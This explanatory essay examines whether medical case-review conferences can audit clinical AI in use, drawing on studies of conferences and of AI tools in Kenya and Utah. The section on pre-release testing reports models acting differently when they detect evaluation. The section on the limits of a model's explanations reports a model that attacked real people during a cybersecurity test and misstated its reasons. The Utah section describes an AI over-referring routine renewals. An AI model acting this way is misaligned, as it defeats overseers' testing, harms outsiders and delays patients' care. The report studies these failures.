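# Using Medical Case Review to Audit AI in Professional Use

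## What a case review is and why it is proposed for AI

A morbidity and mortality conference is a recurring meeting at which clinicians review deaths, complications and errors to learn from them. ("Morbidity" here mostly means complications of treatment.) Surgeons and anaesthetists began holding these meetings in the early twentieth century, and many medical specialties now treat them as standard practice, according to *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023). At the meetings, experts conduct case reviews, examining one event in detail rather than counting many. The event may be an adverse event, which is harm caused by treatment rather than by the patient's underlying illness, or a near miss, which is an error that could have caused harm but did not.

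Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now use AI systems in their daily work, and those systems make mistakes. Some clinicians have proposed reviewing the mistakes of deployed AI (AI in real use rather than under test) in meetings like those used for medical case review. Whether the practice works for AI depends a good deal on what people do during the meetings.

### One conference from start to finish

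*Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pang, Rousseau-Blass and Pang, 2018) gives an unusually complete account of a single conference in veterinary medicine. It describes, in fictionalised form, a ten-year-old mare whose blood oxygen fell sharply while she was recovering from a general anaesthetic for an MRI scan of the forelegs. About thirty people attended: interns and residents, who were required to, along with students, an anaesthesia technician and senior clinicians from several specialties. A first-year resident who had worked on the case presented it, and a senior anaesthetist moderated. They had fifteen minutes for the presentation and ten for discussion.

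The resident followed a fixed order: the situation (a brief statement of what went wrong), the background (history, procedure and timeline), an assessment of why it happened, a short look at the published literature, and recommendations. Most of the thinking went into the assessment, where the method is to keep asking "why?". The mare ran short of oxygen because staff turned her from one side to the other and ventilated her poorly on the way out of the scanner. This happened because the anaesthesia, radiology and animal-handling teams had misunderstood one another, and someone had deflated the cuff of her breathing tube too early. Those mistakes happened because the only anaesthetist was covering cases on both sides of the hospital and was absent when the move began. There was no second anaesthetist that morning because of a planned absence, about which the heads of service had received an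 email.

The group went through each contributing factor. The chief of the equine hospital attends all of these meetings, which matters because a resident doesn't have the authority to make changes such as hiring an anaesthetist. A conference should produce a corrective action, meaning a change with a person responsible and a deadline. De Vos and colleagues advise writing down who will do what, how and when, and warn against conclusions such as "be more careful next time".

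The format varies widely between hospitals. Xiong, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, reviewed 38 studies and found that surgical departments mostly met weekly and covered more cases, while internal medicine departments mostly met monthly and spent longer on each one. Residents usually presented the cases in both. At the three American hospitals in *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events*, the weekly meeting includes a summary of every operation from the previous week, and senior trainees then present the adverse events in depth. The British cardiology department in *What Are the Causes of Death among Patients* meets monthly and covers every death from the previous month.

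### From grading surgeons to finding faults in systems

The idea goes back to Ernest Amory Codman, who joined the surgical staff of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 1895. His "End Result System" used a 5-by-8-inch card for each patient. According to the magazine Proto (2015), the card recorded the diagnosis, the course of the operation and the patient's health a year later. If the treatment had failed, the hospital was to ask why. Codman applied the system to his own work. After a woman died following a gallbladder operation, he wrote, "I made an error of skill of the most gross character".

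He also wanted the results to decide promotions. *The End Results of Health Care* recounts that he protested promotion by seniority by asking to become Surgeon-in-Chief, arguing that his patients had done better than other surgeons'. By then he had given up his full-time post and opened his own dozen-bed hospital. He published its complication rate, one in three patients, and invited other hospitals to send him theirs, but none did. In January 1915, at a meeting of local surgeons, he unveiled a cartoon the size of a bedsheet that showed Boston's patients as an ostrich with its head in the sand, laying golden eggs for the hospital. Some of the audience stormed out. Other physicians sent him fewer patients, and his income fell by nearly 40% over the next year.

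The morbidity and mortality conference grew out of a scheme for judging individuals in public, and early conferences kept much of that approach. The body that accredits American residency programmes has required every programme to hold a conference since 1983. Xiong and colleagues write that the aim has since moved from assigning blame to correcting faults in the system, such as the missing second anaesthetist. The shift is incomplete. De Vos and colleagues cite a paediatric surgery department that rebuilt its conference to look for system errors and still classed 79% of failures as individual ones, down from nearly all before the change. Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference*, want to drop the old name, partly because it implies that a patient must be harmed before a case is reviewed.

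Several similar practices are easy to confuse with the conference. Clinical audit measures care across many patients against explicit criteria. Root cause analysis traces one event back to the conditions that produced it, as in the chain of "whys" about the mare. A conference can use this technique but doesn't have to. In score-based peer review, colleagues grade each other's work and the department keeps each person's grades, which is much closer to what Codman had in mind than the conference is. Chathampally and colleagues insist on keeping the conference separate from any review of individual performance. They argue that criticising a person draws attention away from subtler defects in the system and discourages staff from reporting later errors.

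### A drug interaction, counted and examined

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its proposal for conferences on clinical AI with the case of a 72-year-old who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has symptoms of a bladder infection. The primary care doctor gives the AI the facts, including the warfarin, and asks it to recommend an antibiotic. The AI recommends five days of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and adds that no further medication review is necessary. This antibiotic is an ordinary choice for the infection, but it strengthens the effect of warfarin, and the patient could end up in hospital with internal bleeding. A safe answer would have pointed out the interaction, suggested another antibiotic where appropriate, and prompted the doctor to check how the patient's blood was clotting.

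Suppose the hospital relies on aggregate monitoring, which means tracking the AI's overall error rates and other statistics over time. To use invented numbers, say the AI makes 10,000 antibiotic suggestions a month, 100 of them for patients on warfarin, and gets 20 of those 100 wrong. The overall error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in the ordinary variation from month to month. If the hospital checks only whether the antibiotic suits the diagnosis, all 20 suggestions pass and the error rate doesn't rise at all.

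Monitoring is still useful because it can detect problems that a reviewer of single cases might miss, such as a sudden jump in errors after a software update. A hospital that tracked warfarin patients separately would also see the problem at once, since 20 wrong answers in 100 are hard to miss. But someone has to know that warfarin should be tracked separately, and a case is one way to find that out.

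Reviewers of the single case would start with the doctor's request, which includes the word "warfarin", so missing data can't be the explanation. They would want to know whether the doctor took the AI's last sentence as permission to skip the usual check, whether the prescribing software raised an alert, and whether a pharmacist saw the order. The repair depends on the answers. Mui and colleagues list an automatic check for interactions with warfarin, a reminder to monitor clotting, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk combinations. A review that finds only that the model got it wrong can be as lazy as earlier reviews that found only that the surgeon did. Mui and colleagues also warn against the false choice between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician.

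The reviewers would not learn how often this happens. One bad answer could come from a system that fails one time in five or one time in fifty thousand. De Vos and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a single case may not represent a department's overall performance and is a weak basis for new policy. Codman's scheme combined follow-up of every patient with an inquiry into why treatment failed, and Mui and colleagues likewise propose case review as a complement to monitoring.

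The warfarin answer would merit review even if a pharmacist caught it in time, because a patient safety event, as commonly defined, need only have the potential to cause harm (Duke University, 2026). Clinicians already share such incidents informally. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* collected 2,267 passages from medical forums on Reddit about incidents with AI scribes, which draft the notes of a medical visit. Almost two thirds of the passages dated from 2025. But a forum thread has no audit log (the stored record of the AI's input and output, the version that ran and what the user did), and nobody on the forum is responsible for fixing the problem.

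### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Testing an AI before doctors use it can't cover every clinical context, because there are too many to list beforehand. A model can do acceptably on a benchmark and still fail in a particular context. Mui and colleagues' five cases are themselves written vignettes with model answers, so a tester with the right vignettes could have found every one of these failures in advance, including the one with warfarin. But the tester would have had to know which vignettes to write. Whether a wrong answer reaches a patient also depends on people a test prompt leaves out, such as a hurried doctor or a pharmacist.

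The models themselves can also make testing harder. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening. Models can also detect when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses a measure that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, graders tied internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices went, or how far.

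Test awareness probably shouldn't worry a hospital much when the concern is a gap in drug knowledge, because a model that overlooks an interaction in the clinic will most likely overlook it in a test too. It casts more doubt on results about conduct, such as whether a model admits uncertainty or stays within its instructions, because a model could behave differently at work than it does in a test. Records of real use are the natural place to look for such a difference.

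### How an AI differs from a surgeon under review

A surgeon's bad habit endangers that surgeon's patients, but a flaw in a model can produce the same bad advice at the same time in every hospital that uses it. A fix can reach just as many hospitals, which is perhaps the best reason to review even a single case carefully. However, Mui and colleagues note that a failure may depend on the wording of the request, hidden instructions from whoever set up the system, its settings or the screen design, so a fault found at one hospital may not occur at another, and fixing it may not help there.

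An AI model may also change before its case is reviewed. Large centres typically present a case four to eight weeks after someone reports it, according to Pang and colleagues, and the vendor may well have updated the model by then. Reviewers could be discussing a system no longer in use, without knowing whether its successor has the same fault. Often they can't find out on their own, because the vendor holds much of the record. A hospital has its own charts and can call in its own surgeon, but it may not have access to the model's version number, hidden instructions or full logs.

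The discussion of the mare depended on the question "why?" A surgeon's answer may be defensive, and memory fades, so Chathampally and colleagues want reviewers to speak to the staff involved early. A model will also explain itself on request, but there is less reason to trust its explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which the model, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Advising on antibiotics is very different from carrying out a cyberattack, so this doesn't tell us how often a clinical AI misstates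 its reasons. It does mean that reviewers should treat a model's explanation as one more output to check. Reviewers can't repeat an operation, but they can ask an AI the same question again with a detail changed, if the old version still exists.

The last and perhaps most important difference is that a conference works partly by teaching the people who attend, while discussing a case does not change the AI. The resident who presented the mare's case and some of the thirty listeners presumably watch breathing tubes more closely now. Unless someone adds a check, rewrites its instructions or trains it further, the AI is liable to recommend the same antibiotic to the next patient on warfarin. The doctors at the meeting will have learned to be wary, but doctors at other hospitals will not.

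Three questions therefore need separate answers. Does case review catch failures of deployed AI that testing and monitoring miss? Does anyone correct the failures it catches? And are the findings used to train later models, or does the same mistake go unnoticed in each new version until it happens again?

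## How well case reviews work in medicine

A conference helps patients only if the group discusses the case, somebody learns from it, the hospital then changes something, and the change spares later patients harm. Researchers know most about the early steps, because it is easy to ask people what they thought of a meeting. In a handful of hospitals they have also counted the changes that followed, but they have rarely managed to measure the harm prevented.

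### What participants learn and think

Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, looked for studies published between late 2012 and early 2021 on whether a more standard format makes these meetings work better. They found 16, of which 13 surveyed organisers or participants, and concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to guide best practice". They excluded studies that measured clinical outcomes, so their review does not show whether the meetings make patients safer.

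People surveyed about case reviews mostly think well of them. For *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues (2016) sent a questionnaire to 1,134 people involved in 54 conferences at three French teaching hospitals, and 698 replied. About 90% agreed, wholly or partly, that their meeting was well run, and 63% agreed completely that it improved patient safety. The 38% who didn't reply may have thought less of their meetings.

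Residents were the least convinced of the conference's benefits. Just over half agreed completely that it improved safety, compared with about two thirds of senior physicians. Only 30% agreed completely that it helped train new doctors, compared with 42% of senior physicians. This is a problem for a practice that exists largely to teach residents. Lecoanet and colleagues point out that French residents change units every six months and so don't stay to see improvements. That may explain their answers about safety, but not why they rated the teaching lower than their teachers did.

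Still, politeness doesn't fully explain the ratings. Participants gave higher ratings to conferences that analysed the causes of failures thoroughly, and this held after Lecoanet and colleagues adjusted for other features of the meetings. Ratings were also somewhat higher for conferences that carried out more of their decisions, where 69% of participants agreed completely that the meetings improved safety, compared with 60% elsewhere.

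Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, introduced an eight-slide template for presenters in the ear, nose and throat department at the University of Michigan. They collected 127 responses from attendees over the three monthly meetings before the change and 61 over the three meetings after it. Ratings rose on nearly every question. The average rating for "improvement in patient outcomes" had the largest rise in points, from 2.88 to 3.78, but it reflected attendees' opinion of a presentation, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. The smallest effect was on corrective actions, the part of the meeting that patients depend on most.

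A few researchers have tested what people know rather than how they feel. Slater, Sekhon and colleagues (2020), in *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery*, reviewed 21 studies of changes to surgical conferences. In one study, a department adopted much the same order of presentation as the resident used for the mare, and learners at every level then scored higher on multiple-choice questions about the material. This is decent evidence that people learn more from a well-organised conference than from a rambling one. It doesn't show how much they would have learnt from an hour of reading, or whether they treated patients differently afterwards.

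An AI learns nothing from the discussion of its errors, so for reviews of AI far more rests on whether anyone changes anything.

### Whether hospitals change anything

The fullest figures come from *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016), a study of 59 conferences at the same three French hospitals. For each conference, the researchers read a year's worth of documents, sat in on a meeting, and followed every planned improvement for a year. They asked the conference leaders what had happened, and two investigators checked the answers against the paperwork.

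The researchers found 282 planned improvements from 42 of the 59 conferences and none from the other 17. Staff carried out 66% of the improvements in full and another 10% in part. Only about half had a named person in charge and only 34% had a deadline, so at most about a third were corrective actions in the strict sense, which requires both.

Of the 282 actions the hospitals took, the largest group, 72, were new or amended checklists, protocols and policies. Another 32 involved training and 20 involved equipment. Fourteen were literature reviews, which a department can complete without changing patient care. Only one dealt with having enough staff, and a lack of staff was the problem behind the mare's case.

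The hospitals evaluated whether the changes worked in only 26% of cases, even counting informal impressions, and used an audit or a measured indicator in just 12%. Eight of the 59 conferences (14%) reviewed earlier decisions at each meeting. In most cases, therefore, a department could report that it had made a change, such as writing a new protocol, but didn't know whether it had helped.

François and colleagues also looked for what the productive conferences had in common. They gave each planned improvement up to six points: one for having a person in charge, one for a deadline, up to two for completion and up to two for evaluation. A department's "effectiveness index" was the total for all its improvements. The median was 10, and the middle half of conferences scored from 3 to 43, so some were achieving many times more than others.

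Conferences with a high index tended to have longer meetings, send agendas in advance and analyze failures more thoroughly, but they did not review more cases. After the researchers adjusted for the overlap between features, only two were still associated with a high index: a standard presentation with visual aids (about 2.9 times the odds) and a record of decisions (3.3 times the odds).

The result for written records is probably somewhat circular. The researchers observed one meeting per conference and relied on documents for the rest of the year, so a group that made good decisions but never wrote them down would have scored badly. François and colleagues also warn that they had too few conferences for so many variables. Slides and minutes are probably signs that a department takes the exercise seriously, so the result is weak evidence that slides make hospitals safer.

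Other hospitals have published similar or more striking counts. Churchill, Murphy and Smith (2020), in *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, describe a conference that shifted its focus from education to improving care and then got 82% of its proposed projects started (started, not finished). A hospital in Ottawa introduced a structured model across many specialties and counted 45 policy changes, where it had counted none before. I would be surprised if a large hospital had truly changed no policy after any earlier conference, so

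 some of that contrast may come from better record-keeping.

None of these counts includes a comparison with departments that held no conference, and some of the changes would surely have happened anyway. Occasionally the history of a fault makes the conference's contribution clearer. At Michigan, surgeons were ordering treatment to prevent blood clots while patients were still in the surgical recovery phase, and the orders disappeared from the electronic record when the patients moved to a ward. Residents had known about this for years and had worked around it. After one such case came to the conference, Dermody and colleagues report, the hospital corrected the software for all patients within two weeks. Such a quick repair after years of workarounds is fairly persuasive evidence that the conference mattered, though Dermody and colleagues don't report how many clots the repair prevented.

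### Deaths and complications before and after

De Vos and colleagues found no definitive evidence that conferences achieve their aims, partly because nobody can separate the effect of the conferences from that of other advances in care made at the same time.

The single-hospital studies had mixed results. François and colleagues cite two that found significant falls in adverse events, such as cardiac arrests and pneumonia in patients on ventilators. They cite two others, from a neurosurgery department and a gastrointestinal endoscopy unit, that found no improvement. Among the surgical studies that Slater and colleagues reviewed, one department built its conference into a regular cycle of planning, acting and checking, and had significantly fewer leaks where surgeons had joined sections of bowel. Another group analysed errors at three hospitals and an outpatient centre and sent surgeons report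 cards. It reported lower mortality after adjusting for age, but Slater and colleagues note that the study lacked a proper comparison with the period before. The group also restricted or removed the privileges of 3% of the surgeons, so its scheme was closer to Codman's than to a modern conference.

Even a careful before-and-after comparison at one hospital can mislead. Suppose a department performs 1,000 operations a year and 20 patients die in an average year. By chance, the count will reach 28 or more in about one year in twenty. A year like that alarms people, so the department is likely to start a conference or overhaul an old one soon after. The next year's count will probably be back near 20. The department can then truthfully report that deaths fell by 29% after it introduced the conference, even if the conference had no effect.

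Care also improves for reasons unrelated to case review. Suppose two similar hospitals buy better monitors, and one also starts a case review conference. Deaths fall from 24 to 19 at the hospital with only the monitors, and from 24 to 18 at the hospital with both. A before-and-after study of the second hospital would attribute all six fewer deaths to the conference. Comparing the two hospitals reduces that estimate to one, which could easily be due to chance.

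In rural South Africa, deaths of babies around birth fell from 42 per 1,000 in 1992 to 26 per 1,000 in 1995 while staff audited the deaths, according to *Delivering interventions to reduce the global burden of stillbirths*. But 1992 was the peak, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The share of deaths classed as avoidable also fell, from 19% to none, which is more encouraging, though that classification depends on judgement.

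*Improving Newborn Resuscitation by Making Every Birth a Learning Event* lists similar successes at single sites, including falls of 50% at a hospital in Uganda and, temporarily, at one in Mozambique. A larger programme in India and Kenya, which combined death audits with simulation practice and equipment checks, produced no overall fall. Hospitals with good results have more reason to publish them, so it helps to look at every site that tried the practice, as a five-year study in South Africa did for 54 facilities that had started auditing deaths around birth. Deaths fell at 30% of them and rose at 35%, according to *Prospective study to explore changes in quality of care and perinatal outcomes*. The same article cites a pooled estimate of a 30% reduction across low-resource settings, but pooling doesn't remove this bias if the pooled studies share it. A 2009 review of such audits found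 no randomised trials and had to combine before-and-after comparisons, as *Counting every stillbirth and neonatal death through mortality audit* reports.

### Randomised trials

Since then, researchers have run at least two trials that assigned hospitals at random. One, reported in *Quality of care, risk management, and technology in obstetrics* (Dumont, Fournier and colleagues, 2013), enrolled 46 hospitals in Senegal and Mali. Half carried on as before. A doctor and a midwife from each of the others took a six-day course, including three days on emergency obstetric care and one on reviewing mothers' deaths. Those hospitals then set up committees to review deaths, and outside instructors visited every quarter for two years.

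The researchers compared the change in deaths at hospitals in the programme with the change at the others, which deals with both problems in the invented examples. The odds of a mother dying in hospital fell 15% further under the programme, with a plausible range of 2% to 27%. The benefit was limited to district hospitals and hospitals in the capitals, and regional hospitals elsewhere saw none.

The second trial is closer to the ordinary conference. It took place in French maternity units, where few babies die, and combined a visit to explain national guidelines with a series of morbidity and mortality conferences. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, assessed both trials in its 2020 review, *Reviewing deaths to prevent mothers and children from dying in the future*. It concluded that the French programme may have made little or no difference to deaths among babies around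 birth, but probably reduced illness caused by poor care. The estimated reduction in the odds of such illness was 38%, with a plausible range of 5% to 60%.

These are the best results available for anything resembling a conference, and they are moderately encouraging. But both trials tested reviews combined with other measures. In West Africa, deaths of newborns in their first 24 hours also fell, although the committees were reviewing mothers' deaths. Better obstetric training may explain that, or the reviews may have improved care for both mothers and newborns, but the trial doesn't show which. The Cochrane review of death audits warns that reviewing deaths alone may not achieve what the West African programme did.

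Audit and feedback, in which clinicians receive the results of a clinical audit, is similar to the conference and has far more randomised evidence. The 2026 edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers 292 trials published up to June 2020. In trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. If 60 of every 100 patients were getting the recommended treatment, about 63 would get it afterwards. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers pooled the trials and gave larger ones more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points.

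The trials behind the 2.7-point figure tested feedback reports, which usually concern routine decisions such as prescribing rather than the causes of one bad event, so the figure shouldn't be read as the effect of a conference. A conference could achieve far more than a letter about prescribing habits if it gets faulty software corrected, or less if it ends in "be more careful". The trials are better evidence of how readily professionals change their behaviour when someone shows them a shortfall, and the change is usually small.

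They also offer some clues about what helps. Feedback worked better when performance was poor to begin with, when it included an action plan, and when it came from a colleague the recipient knew. It also worked better when it gave figures for the individual rather than the team. This last finding is uncomfortable for reformers who want to keep individual performance out of the conference. Discussing individual performance is less of a concern for an AI, which has no reputation to protect, but it could still harm the reputation of the doctor who relied on the AI.

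### Whether weak evidence means a weak effect

Research suggests that conferences can lead hospitals to make changes, and reviews of bad outcomes have been part of programmes that reduced harm. Most participants believe that the ordinary monthly conference makes patients safer, but nobody has shown that it does.

Even if a department's conference did prevent deaths, a study of that department would most likely find "no significant effect". Suppose the conference in the department with 20 deaths a year prevents three of them, a 15% reduction like the one in West Africa. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, the department would need about thirty years of records from before the conference began and thirty years from after, and no department stays the same for that long. Saving three lives a year would still easily justify a monthly meeting.

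The same arithmetic makes large effects unlikely. If conferences routinely halved deaths, two or three years of records before and after they began would usually be enough to show it, and the benefit should have appeared across the 54 South African facilities, not just at a few celebrated sites. Conferences therefore probably improve overall death rates modestly or not at all, though a modest improvement would still be worthwhile and larger gains are possible for particular faults.

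Defenders of the conference can also say that most hospitals have never tried it properly. Of the 59 French conferences, 25 thoroughly analysed the failures they discussed, and only three used a structured method to do so. François and colleagues cite an estimate that investigating a case in depth takes 35 hours. This defence has some merit, but if busy doctors rarely find 35 hours to investigate a patient's death, a hospital shouldn't assume they will do so for an AI's wrong answer that a pharmacist caught in time.

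Departments could avoid some of this ignorance by checking whether particular fixes worked, even though they can't detect a small change in overall deaths. Michigan could count how many patients reached the ward without their clot-prevention orders before and after the software changed, and getting an answer wouldn't take decades.

This sort of test is even easier with an AI, because it handles so many similar requests. If a new interaction check cut the unsafe answers in the invented warfarin example from 20 a month to five, one month's records would be enough to show the difference. The hospital would still have to rule out other causes, such as an update to the model in the same month. To do that, it could switch the check on in a randomly chosen half of its clinics and have pharmacists review every warfarin prescription in the other half until the results were known.

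## What expert reviews of AI in use have found

Most expert reviews of AI at work have been closer to clinical audit than to a case conference. Doctors score a sample of the AI's answers on a form and add up the scores. They seldom meet to discuss why one bad answer happened. The scores still give a first idea of how many answers are harmful and how many of those the AI's users notice unaided. In a few places, we can also see what people changed afterwards.

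### Two audits of one tool in Kenya

Few clinical AI tools have had as much expert attention as AI Consult. It belongs to Penda Health, which has 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, officers clicked a button during a visit to get comments from the language model GPT-4o on the notes entered so far.

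*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by Penda's own quality team soon after the launch. The team picked 100 visits at random and read the notes written before the AI's advice, the advice, and the notes written afterwards. It scored each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Of the answers, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and one visit had too little documentation to judge. The team found no unsafe answers.

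A larger audit of the same version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), covered its use from July to September 2024 and was less reassuring. Penda hired 30 doctors from 162 applicants to do the reviewing. After half a day's training and a set of practice records, the doctors judged 1,469 visits, drawn at random within age groups, on a form of about thirty questions. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated the concern as major in 37. The most common fault was an inappropriate drug, followed by failure to mention a diagnosis that the officer should have considered. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

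Luck can't explain the gap between the two audits. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none of them about once in 3,000 tries. The visits came from different months, and the second audit covered only the longest of the four kinds of answer the tool could give. These differences may account for part of the gap, but the reviewers' standards probably account for more. Penda's quality team helped to develop the tool, and the lowest score on the team's scale was for advice that did active harm. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 37 major cases again, many turned out to be judgement calls, and in most of them the AI had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An in-house reviewer might well have scored such an answer as neutral. One reviewer had supplied 10 of the 37 cases.

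If only the major cases count, luck is a reasonable explanation after all, since a sample of 99 would include none of them about one time in twelve. Even with reviewers who caught every harmful answer, finding none in 99 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. That rate would mean about 1,100 harmful answers across the 36,670 consultations that used the tool in those three months.

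The 30 doctors also judged what the clinical officers had written before asking for advice, and found a safety concern in 37% of the notes, nearly five times the rate for the AI. Both rates are relevant to deciding whether to keep the tool.

If a doctor needed ten minutes to read each record and fill in the form (an assumed figure), reviewing all 1,469 records once would take about 245 hours. The AI's answers for the same visits cost $7.81 in total. François and colleagues cite an estimate of 35 hours for an in-depth investigation, so 245 hours would be enough to investigate seven cases. The audit covers far more cases, but a doctor who spends ten minutes on each record is unlikely to discover something like a missing anaesthetist.

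### Errors outside the reviewers' view

Penda replaced the button in January 2025. The new version checks every visit in the background and shows the officer a green, yellow or red signal at each stage. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal before going on.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In the trial, six family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience in Kenya, judged 1,000 answers that had come with red alerts. They rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and 11 of those as plainly so. That rate is about half the earlier audit's, but the version, the reviewers and the question had all changed, so the drop doesn't show that the tool had become twice as safe.

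The physicians saw only red alerts, so they could not find visits in which the AI showed green but should have raised an alert. Korom and colleagues' study suggests that there are many such visits. In that study, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 68% of visits where the AI's last signal on treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green. Some of the errors found in green visits may reflect strict marking, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Still, the AI evidently passes many treatment decisions that doctors would not. The warfarin answer, which wrongly assured the user that no further medication review was necessary, was an error of this kind.

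Reviewers also depend on what somebody wrote down. If a patient has chest pain but the officer never asks about it, it will be missing from the notes used by both the AI and the reviewing doctor. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria by having on-site physicians examine and treat the same patients as the health workers. The physicians then assessed the health workers' care plans, written with and without AI feedback, but didn't know which were which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided another check that didn't depend on anyone's notes. This method is expensive and hardly routine, but it can reveal symptoms that are missing from the record.

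### Doctors checking prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI may not start a new treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase of the pilot, a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and so can stop an error rather than count it afterward, as the Kenyan reviewers did.

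Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals, and called the remaining referrals overly cautious. Overall, the AI and the physicians agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. The AI was too cautious in about nine and too ready to renew in six or seven. Before renewing those six or seven, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

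A more favorable figure of 97% should be interpreted with some care. When the first physician withheld a renewal, a second one reviewed the case, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either of them approved it. No second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, so the second reviews could only raise the figure. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each request on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they would have lacked that information too. The sample was also small. Utah's AI office has since begun an independent review.

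About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its physicians and AI disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The two have since formed a joint working group.

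That answer holds only for the first phase. According to Fortune (2026), a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug category and 10% of interactions after that. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 patients in total, and according to a summary by the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, physicians then review every decision retrospectively for the next 1,000 patients. In all these accounts, physicians go from approving renewals in advance to reviewing them afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills.

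The main lesson the company has drawn from the reviews so far is that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, as its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare. This could help patients, because a needless referral can leave them waiting for medicine. But the evidence of overcaution comes from physicians employed by a company that wants to renew more prescriptions. According to ACDIS, the state office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

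### What the reviews changed

Penda's 100-case audit found no dangerous advice, but the reviewers noticed many visits in which the AI's comment was right and the officer had ignored it. Officers were also using the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda therefore replaced the button with the version that runs automatically.

The new version had its own problem. During the first month, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts than among colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. Penda's staff read the alerts and found most of them sound, which ruled out poor alerts as the explanation. Staff who sat in on visits at every clinic found that the system was too slow for advice to arrive in time. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds, colleagues coached the officers, and Penda showed each officer how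 their figures compared with everyone else's.

The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers who could see the alerts, while it stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. In the first month, officers with the tool had made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that chance could explain. In the following seven weeks they made 13% fewer. Reading the alerts spared the engineers from rewriting ones that were mostly fine. But Penda did several things at once, so the reading can't explain all of the improvement, and the coaching may well have mattered more.

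Since 2020, any member of Penda's staff has also been able to report a safety concern, and its quality team reviews every report. This is the closest thing in Kenya to a case conference on AI. Staff filed 12 reports during the ten weeks of Korom and colleagues' study. For each one, reviewers asked whether the AI had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it. In no case had its advice created a new danger. In six, its alerts might have averted or reduced the harm if the officer had been able to see them or had followed them. In three others, the AI itself fell short. One of those patients received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and the AI had not suggested a safer one.

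Two of the 12 patients died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the AI produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the officer treating the child saw them, because at the time the system didn't reliably display red alerts or record who had acknowledged them. A doctor scoring only the AI's answers would have rated this advice highly, but reviewing the whole case showed that it may never have reached the officer.

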